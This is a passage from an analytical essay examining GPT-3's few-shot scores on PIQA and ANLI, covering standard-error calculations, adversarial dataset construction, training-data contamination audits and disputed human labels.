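One likely reason is that a PIQA prompt needs little explanation. It states a goal, such as "How to apply sealant to wood", and the solutions read like the next sentence of a web page on the subject. The model also had no answer style to learn, unlike on WebQuestions, where demonstrations helped far more. The demonstrations could have helped only by improving the model's grasp of physics, and fifty unrelated examples about household tasks are unlikely to do that.

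The scores also rise slowly with model size, which Brown and colleagues call "relatively shallow scaling". Going from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters added 10 points to the few-shot score, and the next tenfold increase added 5.6. The last step, from 13 to 175 billion, added 2.4 points, or about 2.1 per tenfold increase. If that rate held, which is a crude assumption, reaching the human score would take about six more tenfold increases.

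At equal size, fine-tuning had a clear advantage. OpenAI's 350-million-parameter model scored 70.2% zero-shot, nine points below the fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on the same questions. The smallest prompted model to overtake RoBERTa-Large had 13 billion parameters, about 37 times as many, and did so only with fifty demonstrations. The two models also differ in design and training text, so this factor is only a rough estimate of the extra size needed to do without the 16,000 labelled examples.

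### The remark about cheese

In the paper's discussion of limitations, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had "noticed informally" that GPT-3 seemed to have special difficulty with "common sense physics", even though it did well on datasets such as PIQA. Their example of this type of question was "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?"

They don't say how many such questions they tried, how they worded the prompt, whether it contained demonstrations or what GPT-3 answered. The model may have said that the cheese would melt, changed its answer from one attempt to the next, or written something irrelevant. It is also unclear what they were comparing the difficulty with when they called it "special". In the next sentence they turn to weaknesses they had measured, but these are in comparing sentences and reading comprehension, not in physics.

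So the remark is weak evidence. Still, it comes from the people who had worked with the model longest, and they mentioned the PIQA record in the same sentence. There is little reason to think they imagined the problem, but the paper doesn't show how common it was.

GPT-3's PIQA score of 82.8% is consistent with many such failures. A model would get that score if it answered about 66% of the questions reliably and chose at random between the two options on the rest. This split is a simplification, but a model with that score could still fail on a whole class of physical questions. RoBERTa averaged a similar 79.2% but did little better than chance on questions where the answer depended on the word "cold". Brown and colleagues did not publish a breakdown by word for GPT-3, so it is unknown whether it had the same weakness.

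### Ranking two solutions and answering a question

GPT-3 didn't have to produce a solution to a PIQA problem, only to give the correct one of two written solutions the higher probability. When the solutions differ by one word, everything before that word cancels out. For the sealant question, with A for "brush on" and B for "drip on", the comparison is

log P(A) − log P(B) = [log P("brush" | goal, "Using a brush,") − log P("drip" | goal, "Using a brush,")] + a similar difference for each later word

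If each verb is one token, both solutions have the same length, and averaging over tokens doesn't change which one scores higher. The model gets the question right if it assigns "brush" a higher probability than "drip" at that point, or if the rest of the sentence is enough more probable after "brush" to make up the difference. A familiar phrase from painting instructions might be enough to produce the right answer.

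The strawberry question is harder to settle this way. "From the top of the strawberry" and "from the bottom of the strawberry" are both ordinary phrases, so the model's choice may depend on which one better fits the later words about the stem popping off. To judge that, the model has to connect the direction of the push with where the stem is. PIQA contains questions of both types, and the overall score does not separate them.

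A correct ranking is also weak evidence of what the model would write on its own. Suppose it gives the correct solution a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and the wrong one 10⁻²¹. It gets the question right because the correct solution is ten times as likely, but it would almost never write either one. The advice it did write could be quite different, and possibly bad.

This explains less about the cheese question than it seems to, because that question has only two sensible answers and could be scored in the same way as PIQA, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The options would still differ in content. A PIQA solution describes a procedure in about twenty words, and the model can assess each word in its context. "Yes" and "No" contain no physical detail, so the model has to work out what happens to the cheese before it produces the first word of its answer.

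GPT-3 could sometimes handle questions with one-word answers. On BoolQ, where the answers are also yes or no, it scored 76.4% on the test set with 32 demonstrations, but only 60.5% on the development set with none. If the team asked its physics questions without demonstrations, as people do when trying out a model informally, some of GPT-3's difficulty may have come from the lack of demonstrations rather than from the physics.

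Later researchers often show the model both PIQA solutions at once. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) lists them as options in its prompts. *PAFT* (2025), a study of how models handle differently worded prompts, labels them A and B and has the model reply with a letter. A model that sees both solutions can compare them, whereas GPT-3 scored each one without seeing the other, so scores from the two formats are not strictly comparable.

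### Instructions and outcomes

The cheese question also differs from PIQA in that it describes an action and asks for its result. A PIQA goal usually states the result someone wants, and the solutions are ways to achieve it.

The web is full of text that explains how to achieve a goal. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reproduces a PIQA question about removing the smell from a garbage disposal, where the options are to grind up ice cubes made of vinegar or of soda. Anyone who has read enough household tips will pick vinegar, even without knowing why it works. By contrast, few people write that their cheese stayed solid in the fridge. A later section examines this gap in written text as one of the explanations for GPT-3's shortfall on physical common sense.

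Bisk and colleagues wrote that future systems might match people on PIQA by finding a large source of similar text and fine-tuning heavily on it, which would miss the point of the test. GPT-3 was not fine-tuned, but the web pages in its training text include many instructions. Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) write in *PROST* that solving PIQA by reasoning would require understanding thousands of human experiences, while their own questions are about simple outcomes, such as which of four objects is most likely to break when dropped.

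The cheese question also requires combining two facts, that cheese melts when it gets warm and that a fridge keeps things cold. According to the survey *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), language models were good at capturing an object's uses (boats can be driven) and its properties (boats require fuel), but had trouble connecting the two. GPT-3 could have captured both facts and still answered incorrectly. The studies behind this finding date from 2019 and 2020 and don't cover GPT-3, so this is only a plausible explanation.

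Some PIQA questions ask for instructions but also require predicting an outcome, so they test much the same ability as the cheese question. To answer the egg question, one has to predict what happens when someone releases a squeezed bottle, and the wrong solution includes the false prediction that continued pushing creates suction. The paper doesn't report separately how GPT-3 did on such questions.

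ARC, a school science test also used in the 2020 paper, has questions closer to the one about cheese. In an example from its harder part, George wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and the model must choose whether dry, wet, oily or lotion-covered palms will produce the most heat. On this part, GPT-3 was 27 points behind the best fine-tuned system. That fits the idea that GPT-3 was worse at predicting outcomes than at choosing instructions, but ARC also covers biology and other school subjects, and its harder part consists of questions that simple methods had failed to answer. Isolating the effect would require asking about the same physical facts both as outcomes and as instructions, and scoring the answers the same way, which Brown and colleagues did not do.

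## Adversarial entailment: the ANLI scores round by round

For ANLI, Nie and colleagues had people write questions until a model got one wrong, and built the test from the questions it missed. PIQA's makers instead used an algorithm to discard questions that a model could answer too easily. GPT-3 scored 36.8% on the first round of ANLI questions (R1), 34.0% on the second (R2) and 40.2% on the third (R3). Guessing gives about 33%, and only the R3 score is clearly better than that.

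### Give-away wording in earlier tests

Before ANLI, the standard entailment datasets were SNLI and MultiNLI. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label. To save effort, many reused simple patterns. For example, an easy way to contradict the premise that my sister is playing is to write that she is sleeping. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, list other patterns from earlier research. Negation often signals a contradiction, and a vague noun such as "animal" often a hypothesis that follows from the premise.

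A model that learns such patterns can often predict the label without the premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed this with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypotheses, it performed well on both datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that on six of ten entailment datasets, a model without the premises did better than always choosing the most frequent label.

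Nie and colleagues measured the effect with RoBERTa. Fine-tuned on both datasets, it scored 92.6% on SNLI and 90.8% on MultiNLI. A version trained and tested on hypotheses alone still scored 71.8% and 62.0%. So even without the premise, RoBERTa kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing on SNLI and half of it on MultiNLI.

### Writing questions that fool a model

The writers worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each received a premise and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label. The model then classified the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again with the same premise, up to five times in R1 and ten in the later rounds. Otherwise, the writer explained why the model had probably gone wrong.

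Two other people checked each pair on which the model and the writer disagreed, because the writer could be the one who was wrong. If both agreed with the writer, the team accepted the pair, and if only one did, a third person decided. Writers earned a bonus for each pair that passed. The development and test sets contain only these verified model errors, while the training sets also include pairs the model classified correctly.

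After each round, the team trained a stronger opponent on the new data. The opponent in R1 was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In R2 it was a group of RoBERTa models also trained on R1 and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The system picked one at random for each attempt so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model. The RoBERTa models in R3 were also trained on R2. The premises in R1 and R2 came from Wikipedia. R3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and instructions from the website WikiHow.

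| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | BERT-Large | RoBERTa models | RoBERTa models with more training |
| Training pairs | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average number of attempts per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Share of pairs that were verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

In one R3 item, the premise is a news report about a motorcyclist who left the road and hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary." RoBERTa predicted "neither", but the right label is "definitely correct" because, as the writer explained, "Lampposts don't typically move." The item therefore tests physical common sense as well as entailment.

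### GPT-3's scores and those of smaller models

The table shows the percentage of ANLI questions answered correctly, according to Brown and colleagues. The best fine-tuned scores of the time come from the paper that introduced ANLI. RoBERTa scored highest on R1, and XLNet, another pretrained network from 2019, scored highest on R2 and R3.

| Round | Seven smaller models, few-shot | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned score |
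|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 30.9–33.5 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 36.8 | 73.8 |
| R2 | 31.4–35.7 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 50.7 |
| R3 | 32.7–36.0 | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 48.3 |

None of the smaller models did noticeably better than guessing, with or without demonstrations. On R3, doing better required both GPT-3's size and several demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 35.1% with one demonstration, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 34.5% with the full set.

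The demonstrations, nominally 50, came from the training sets, where the opponent model had classified at least 70% of the pairs correctly, so they were probably easier on average than the test questions.

### How much of this could be luck

If a model guesses among three equally common labels on n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ n)

The standard error is 1.49 percentage points for R1 and R2, which have 1,000 questions each, and 1.36 points for R3, which has 1,200. GPT-3's few-shot scores are therefore 2.3 standard errors above chance on R1, 0.4 on R2 and 5.0 on R3, so the R2 score is consistent with guessing.

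The R1 score is harder to judge. A guesser would do that well about one time in a hundred, but Brown and colleagues reported 72 ANLI scores, for eight models in three settings on three rounds. One score this high would be unsurprising even if all 72 came from guessing. However, this one came from the largest model with the most demonstrations, where any real ability would be expected to appear first. Counting only GPT-3's own nine scores, the chance that luck alone would produce at least one this high is about 9%. The score is therefore weak evidence of some ability on R1.

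The probability of matching GPT-3's few-shot R3 score by guessing is less than one in a million, so even 72 attempts would be very unlikely to produce it. All the scores other than GPT-3's few-shot results on R1 and R3 lie within two standard errors of chance.

Some of the models may have given the same answer every time instead of guessing at random. Three of the eight zero-shot scores on R1 are exactly 33.4%, the score a model would get by always answering "True", since 334 of the 1,000 hypotheses follow from their premises. This may be a coincidence, as the paper doesn't show how often each model gave each answer. Chance doesn't affect the score of a model that always gives the same answer. The formula above therefore gives the largest possible standard error for a model whose answers are unrelated to the questions, and the R3 result is, if anything, slightly stronger than calculated.

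The size of the R3 sample is also unclear. According to a caption in the GPT-3 paper, the R3 results come from a development set of 1,500 questions and have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. But the development and test sets each have 1,200 questions, and the paper's appendix lists the ANLI scores as test scores. The standard deviation of 1.2 points is based on 1,500 questions; with 1,200, it would be 1.4. The discrepancy hardly matters, because GPT-3 would be 5.6 standard errors above chance with 1,500 questions and 5.0 with 1,200. If the scores did come from the development set, they could be slightly inflated, because the team used development sets to choose the number of demonstrations.

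### "Almost half the gap"

According to the same caption, GPT-3 closes "almost half the gap" between chance and the best system on R3. This fraction is calculated like the normalised score, but with the best system's score in place of the maximum, which gives (40.2 − 33.3) / (48.3 − 33.3), or 46%. The claim is correct for R3 but not for ANLI as a whole. For comparison, the table includes a RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues fine-tuned on ANLI and the older datasets with the premises removed.

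| Round | Gap between chance and best score (points) | Share closed by GPT-3 | Score of RoBERTa without premises | Share closed by RoBERTa without premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40.5 | 9% | 49.7 | 40% |
| R2 | 17.4 | 4% | 46.3 | 75% |
| R3 | 15.0 | 46% | 42.8 | 63% |

GPT-3 closed a large share of the gap between chance and the best system on R3 partly because the best system did so poorly there. The same lead over chance would have closed only 17% of the gap on R1. Even if the best system's score is treated as exact, sampling error in GPT-3's score means the R3 share could be anywhere from about 27% to 64%.

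A model that saw only the hypotheses, never the premises, closed more of the gap than GPT-3 did, which further complicates the comparison. ANLI's hypotheses evidently contain patterns that give away the answers, but these differ from the patterns in SNLI and MultiNLI. When RoBERTa was trained only on the hypotheses from those two older datasets, it scored between 29% and 33% on the three ANLI rounds, no better than guessing.

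On R2 and R3, the full RoBERTa model barely beat the one without premises. Nie and colleagues attributed this to very hard test questions rather than poor training data, because RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored about 86% on MultiNLI. Their explanation seems right, but the small gap also means that much of the fine-tuned systems' lead over chance on these rounds could come from wording patterns in the training set. GPT-3 was given at most a few dozen examples, so it had little opportunity to learn those patterns.

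### Scores of models that were not the opponent

BERT-Large scored 0% on R1 because the team built the test set entirely from its errors. The RoBERTa models used to build R2 and R3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on those rounds. They scored above zero because each question had fooled only one model in the group, but they still did worse than guessing.

Such a test can reverse the ranking of two models. After the same training on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored four points higher than BERT on MultiNLI. But on R3, whose examples were written to fool RoBERTa models, RoBERTa scored 22.1% and BERT scored 28.8%.

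Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this effect more generally in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered test sets with AFLite, the algorithm that PIQA's makers had used, and tried 18 models as the adversary. The stronger the adversary, the more the evaluated models' scores fell. Smaller experiments on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, another adversarially collected dataset, gave similar results, and the adversary's own score fell disproportionately.

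GPT-3 was never the opponent, so the selection of questions probably lowered its score less than RoBERTa's. The effect could still have been large. Suppose the opponent misjudges 90 of 1,000 hypotheses, close to the rate of verified errors in R2 and R3, and a second model misjudges 150, including 60 of those 90. The second model is right 85% of the time overall, but on a test made from the opponent's 90 errors it gets only 30 right, or 33%, the score expected from random guessing.

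After training on SNLI, MultiNLI and R1, BERT scored 32.6% on R2 but 91.3% on SNLI. Some of the SNLI score came from wording that gave away the answer, but a model that scores that high is not guessing. A score at chance on R2 therefore doesn't show that a model can't judge entailment.

GPT-3 is difficult to compare directly with the fine-tuned record holders. The questions in R2 and R3 targeted RoBERTa's weaknesses, which favours GPT-3, but the record holders had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of questions made in the same way. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

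### RTE and CB

SuperGLUE contains two entailment tests, RTE and CB, that were not designed to fool models. RTE has two labels, for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, and CB has the same three labels as ANLI. The table gives percentages from Brown and colleagues.

| Test | GPT-3, zero-shot (development) | GPT-3, one-shot (development) | GPT-3, few-shot (development) | GPT-3, few-shot (test) | Fine-tuned BERT-Large (test) | Best fine-tuned system (test) |
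|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 63.5 | 70.4 | 72.9 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| CB, accuracy | 46.4 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| CB, F1 | 42.8 | 52.5 | 57.2 | 52.0 | 75.7 | 93.9 |

On RTE, GPT-3 roughly matched a fine-tuned BERT-Large and closed about 45% of the gap between guessing and the best system, so it could judge entailment to some extent when the questions were not selected for difficulty. Brown and colleagues wrote that only the largest model did convincingly better than random, which they put at 56%. That seems high for a test with two labels. The 13-billion-parameter model probably had some ability too, since it scored 62.8% zero-shot on the 277 development questions, about four standard errors above 50%.

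The CB results are less encouraging than the accuracy suggests. F1 on this test combines precision and recall for each of the three labels, then averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. GPT-3's F1 of 57.2 on the development set is what a model would get by scoring about 86 on each of the two common labels and zero on the rare one, "neither". GPT-3 may therefore have failed to recognise "neither", though this is only an inference from the averages, and the development set has just 56 questions. If it also failed to recognise "neither" on ANLI, where a third of the test questions have that label, it could not have scored above 67% there.

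GPT-3 also scored at chance on WiC, and Brown and colleagues suggested that it was weak at comparing two pieces of text. They thought that reading text in only one direction might be a cause, which a later section examines.

### The higher score on R3

GPT-3 scored highest on R3, the hardest round for fine-tuned systems. Luck may account for part of this. Its R3 score was 3.4 points higher than its R1 score, which is only 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. The gap between R3 and R2 was 6.2 points, or 3.0 times the standard error, which is harder to attribute to luck.

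The order of difficulty for fine-tuned systems partly reflects which models were the opponents in each round. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds, fell from 73.8% on R1, where BERT was the opponent, to 44.4% on R3, where RoBERTa models were. BERT, with the same training, fell less, from 57.4% to 43.5%. GPT-3 is a different model and was not fine-tuned, so there is little reason to expect the same order of difficulty for it. The choice of opponent doesn't explain the difference between R2 and R3, however, because RoBERTa models were the opponents in both.

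That difference is more likely due to the text itself. All the premises in R2 come from Wikipedia, and many of its questions depend on numbers and dates. R3 has fewer such questions and more everyday prose. It also borrows some premises from RTE, on which GPT-3 did fairly well. Unfamiliarity with Wikipedia is probably not the problem, because GPT-3's training covered it more than three times. The R3 test set includes 200 questions with Wikipedia premises, and GPT-3's accuracy on them would help separate the effect of the source from that of the round, but Brown and colleagues published only the overall score.

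Another possibility is that a rough grasp of the text is enough to answer more examples correctly in R3 than in the earlier rounds. Talman and colleagues corrupted the ANLI data in various ways and measured how much RoBERTa's accuracy fell.

| Condition (RoBERTa, % correct) | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Numbers deleted from the test | 58.7 | 43.8 | 45.1 |
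| Nouns deleted from the test | 43.7 | 36.0 | 32.4 |
| Words of the test in random order | 35.5 | 33.8 | 36.0 |
| Nouns deleted from the training data only | 57.6 | 40.3 | 41.0 |

Deleting the numbers lowered RoBERTa's score by 15 points on R1 but didn't lower it on R3. With no nouns in its training data, it still scored 41.0% on R3, slightly more than GPT-3. A score of about 40% on this round therefore doesn't require a precise understanding of how the two texts relate. But RoBERTa could learn shortcuts from a large training set, while GPT-3 had only its demonstrations and what it had learned from general text. Testing GPT-3 on R3 without the premises would have shown how much of its 40.2% depended on reading them, but the 2020 paper reports no such test.

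## Audits of the test data: leaked text, disputed labels and the human ceiling

GPT-3's training text included some of the web pages that PIQA questions were based on, which may have raised its score on that test. On ANLI, some of the answer labels are open to dispute, and if a label is wrong, a correct answer is counted as an error.

### The search for leaked text

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training text. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used a program to delete any run of 13 words that also occurred in a benchmark, along with a window of 200 characters around it. The program left runs found in more than ten documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate. A bug made it fail on long documents such as books. Training GPT-3 again would have cost too much, so the team measured how much the remaining overlap affected the scores.

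OpenAI flagged every test item that shared a run of N words with any training document, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. They chose N for each benchmark so that only about 5% of its items were shorter than N words, with a minimum of 8 (except for word puzzles) and a maximum of 13. If GPT-3 does worse on the unflagged items, called the clean subset, than on the whole test, leaked text may have helped it. Google later used the same range for its GLaM and FLAN models, according to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024).

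Some of the matches the audit found were not leaks. It flagged more than 90% of the reading test DROP, but every matching document contained only the passage, which the prompt supplies anyway, and not the questions or answers. The team also searched all the text they had collected but trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so some matching pages were not in GPT-3's training data. However, the method misses pages that reword the test material.

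A lower score on clean items, those not flagged for overlap with the training data, doesn't prove a leak. On the easier anagram task, GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the flagged items and 37.4% of the others. But the flagged items were mostly trivial ones such as "kayak = kayak", which need no unscrambling and are therefore easier for any model, whatever its training data.

The table gives GPT-3's few-shot results on the two tests that matter most here.

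| Test | N | Items flagged | Score on flagged items (%) | Score on clean items (%) | Score on all items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (development) | 8 | 526 of 1,838 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| ANLI R1 | 13 | 200 of 1,000 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 36.8 |
| ANLI R2 | 13 | 177 of 1,000 | 29.4 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| ANLI R3 | 13 | 196 of 1,200 | 38.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |

### Memorised or merely easier: the flagged PIQA questions

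GPT-3 scored 10.6 points higher on the flagged PIQA questions than on the clean ones. The gap is about six times its standard error, so luck doesn't explain it. If GPT-3 had been only as accurate on the flagged questions as on the clean ones, it would have answered 56 fewer correctly.

The team had assembled the training text before PIQA's test set came out, and the test labels were private. But the training text included some of the web pages that PIQA's crowdworkers had used for inspiration. If a worker copied a sentence from one of these pages as the correct solution and changed one word to make the wrong one, training on the page would make the original sentence more probable. Likelihood scoring could then favor the correct solution even though the model had never seen a label. However, a run of eight matching words may instead be in the goal or in the part that both solutions share,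 where it gives little help in choosing between them.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the copied questions were simply easier. They cited a model 25 times smaller, presumably the one with 6.7 billion parameters, which showed a similar drop on the clean subset despite having much less capacity to memorise. They didn't publish its figures and acknowledged that they could not rigorously prove their explanation.

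Their explanation is plausible. Someone who knew the job wrote the original sentence, and the wrong solution is an altered copy of it, so a model may give the copy a lower probability even if it was never trained on the page. Models can do well using such cues. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the question text from HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending, and about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. The effect is probably stronger there than on PIQA, because a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings.

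The argument from the smaller model depends on the assumption that larger models benefit more from leaked text. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model family from Meta, gained 6% on HellaSwag's leaked items and 11% on ARC's, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained 5% and 6%. The pattern is uneven, though, because the 13-billion-parameter version gained only on ARC.

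On PIQA, the advantage on overlapping questions seems to depend little on model size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta flagged 55% of PIQA as overlapping and estimated that the overlap had raised the scores of its three model sizes by 8.5, 7.9 and 8.1 points. Meta chose the flagging threshold that gave the largest significant effect, so these estimates are probably high, and they are not comparable with GPT-3's three-point drop. The similar gains across sizes would fit flagged questions that were easier for every model, but also leaked text that even the smallest model had fully memorised. Easier questions seem the likelier explanation for most of GPT-3's drop, though memorisation may account for some of it.

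The drop still puts GPT-3's record in doubt, because its 79.3% on the clean questions is practically the same as the fine-tuned RoBERTa's 79.2% on the development questions. But RoBERTa's figure includes the flagged questions. If they were easier for RoBERTa too, and its score also fell by three points without them, GPT-3 would keep its whole lead of about three points.

GPT-3 set the official record on the test set, scoring 82.8% against the previous best system's 79.4%. Brown and colleagues found similar amounts of overlap in the test and development sets, so deducting three points seems reasonable and would leave GPT-3 at 79.8%. They do not report separate RoBERTa scores for the flagged and clean questions, which would have resolved much of the uncertainty.

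Rewording the questions is another way to reduce the effect of memorised text. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models from six families on PIQA and on a paraphrased version of it. The models ranked largely the same on both, so exact wording probably doesn't decide which models do well on PIQA. However, a leak that helped all the models about equally might not change the ranking, and GPT-3 was not among the 23.

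### No sign of a leak on ANLI

Removing the flagged items moved GPT-3's ANLI scores by at most one point. The model scored higher on flagged items than on clean ones in R1 and lower in R2 and R3, but none of these differences exceeds 1.5 standard errors. Only its R3 score was clearly above chance, and it remains 4.8 standard errors above chance on the clean items.

This is unsurprising. GPT-3 had probably read many of the Wikipedia premises, but that doesn't reveal whether a newly written hypothesis follows from them.

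In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that contamination played no part in the scores on ANLI or on the four other entailment tests they examined. They trained two models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. Almost every ANLI item shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training text. With the strictest threshold, the overlap appeared to raise the scores, but so few items remained clean that the researchers dismissed this as an artefact.

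### What kinds of inference ANLI requires

A leak can't explain the ANLI scores, so the content of the questions matters more. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist with ten years' experience spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development pairs with what a person would need to find the right label. The scheme has 40 types of tag under a few broad headings, and a pair can have several tags. A second linguist annotated 200 of the pairs, and the two agreed on the broad tags 92% of the time and on the finer ones 75% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

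The last column of the table gives the average probability, over all three rounds, that a RoBERTa model assigned to the correct label. This model was one of the opponents used in R3.

| Type of inference | Examples | R1 (%) | R2 (%) | R3 (%) | RoBERTa, probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, idioms, cause and effect | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 | 0.44 |
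| Reference | What a pronoun or name refers to, family relations | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 0.41 |
| Tricky | Rearranged sentences, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning | Outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 0.45 |

About 60% of the ANLI pairs require reasoning that goes beyond the two texts. For example, one hypothesis mentions the land of koalas and kangaroos, and the reader has to know that this is Australia. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 has difficulty comparing two pieces of text, but a low ANLI score can also reflect missing knowledge of the world.

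Reference was the hardest category overall for the models Williams and colleagues tested, followed by the tricky and reasoning categories. Within reasoning, RoBERTa did best on statements likely to be true and worst on debatable ones, which often contain opinions. It usually did worse on statements that depended on outside facts than on statements about parts and wholes, such as New York City being on the East Coast.

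However, the differences between the broad categories are small, and they partly reflect the choice of opponent models, since each round contains more of the types that its opponent handled badly. Numerical questions became less common after R1, probably in part because the later opponents had been trained on R1's examples. Brown and colleagues didn't break down GPT-3's scores by type, so its hardest category is unknown.

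### Wrong and ambiguous labels in ANLI

The linguist disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of the pairs in R1, 2.5% in R2 and 2.2% in R3, and considered another 3% or so ambiguous. Some labels depend on the date. One premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is "definitely correct", which was true in 2019, when the hypothesis was written. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model that correctly calculated the ages from the current year would have been marked wrong.

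Adversarial collection tends to select for bad labels, because when a writer mislabels a pair and the model classifies it correctly, the disagreement looks like a model error. According to Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of pairs in R1, but checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.3% of pairs. In R2 and R3, about half of the apparent errors failed the check.

Two or three checkers can't catch everything. Suppose that 40% of people would accept the writer's label and the other 60% would choose a different one. A pair passes if at least two out of three checkers accept the label, and the probability of that is

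3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.35

About a third of such pairs would therefore enter the test with a label that most people reject.

### One hundred opinions per question

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected far more opinions per question. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new judgements for each of 4,645 items from three older tests, SNLI, MultiNLI and αNLI. αNLI asks which of two explanations better connects the beginning and end of a story, and is unrelated to ANLI despite the similar name. The SNLI and MultiNLI items are more contentious than most because the researchers chose those on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed.

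In one item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old label was that this follows, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither", presumably because people sometimes wear headphones without playing anything. In another item, a person glides with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators thought this followed, and fifty chose "neither".

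The researchers also asked a separate panel of 100 people to judge 200 items from each dataset. The table compares that panel's majority answer with both the old labels and the new majority labels. It also includes scores that Madaan and colleagues measured for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), which has 405 billion parameters.

| Disputed items from | Items whose majority label changed (%) | Panel, old labels (%) | Panel, new labels (%) | Llama 3.1, old labels (%) | Llama 3.1, new labels (%) |
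|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 25 | 77.5 | 94 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| MultiNLI | 32 | 66 | 86 | 64.0 | 69.7 |

On the disputed MultiNLI items, Llama 3.1 matched the old labels about as often as the panel did, so a higher score against those labels would not necessarily mean better judgement. Against the new labels, the panel scored 16 points higher than the model, which still had room to improve. The disputed items make up only about a sixth of each development set. The changed labels amount to 3.8% of SNLI's full development set and 5.1% of MultiNLI's, although some of the items that the researchers left out may also have wrong labels.

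Accuracy counts only the model's top answer, so it is a crude measure when people are evenly split. Nie, Zhou and Bansal therefore also used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare the model's probabilities for the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. Let p be the human shares, q the model's probabilities and m the average of the two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m), measures how far p is from m and is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the labels. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), and the distance is its square root. The distance is zero when p and q are identical, and its maximum is about 0.83 with natural logarithms.

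In the parachute item, p is 0.5 for "follows", 0.5 for "neither" and 0 for "contradicts". Suppose that one model gives these labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The average m is then 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and

KL(p‖m) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

KL(q‖m) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

The divergence is 0.102 and the distance is 0.32. A second model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has a distance of 0.07. Both models give "follows" the highest probability, so they get the same credit for accuracy, but the second model's probabilities are much closer to the spread of human opinion.

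Two panels of 100 people differed by an average distance of 0.06 on the SNLI items and 0.07 on the MultiNLI items. On SNLI, the best of the fine-tuned models of 2020 was 0.22 from the shares of people choosing each label. On MultiNLI, all of them were between 0.31 and 0.32 away, slightly worse than the 0.30 that results from giving each label a probability of one third. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. Madaan and colleagues later tested six Llama and Mistral models and found that the larger ones were closer than the smaller ones. All six were closer to the human shares than equal probabilities would be, but much further from people than the two panels were from each other.

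### What a careful person could score

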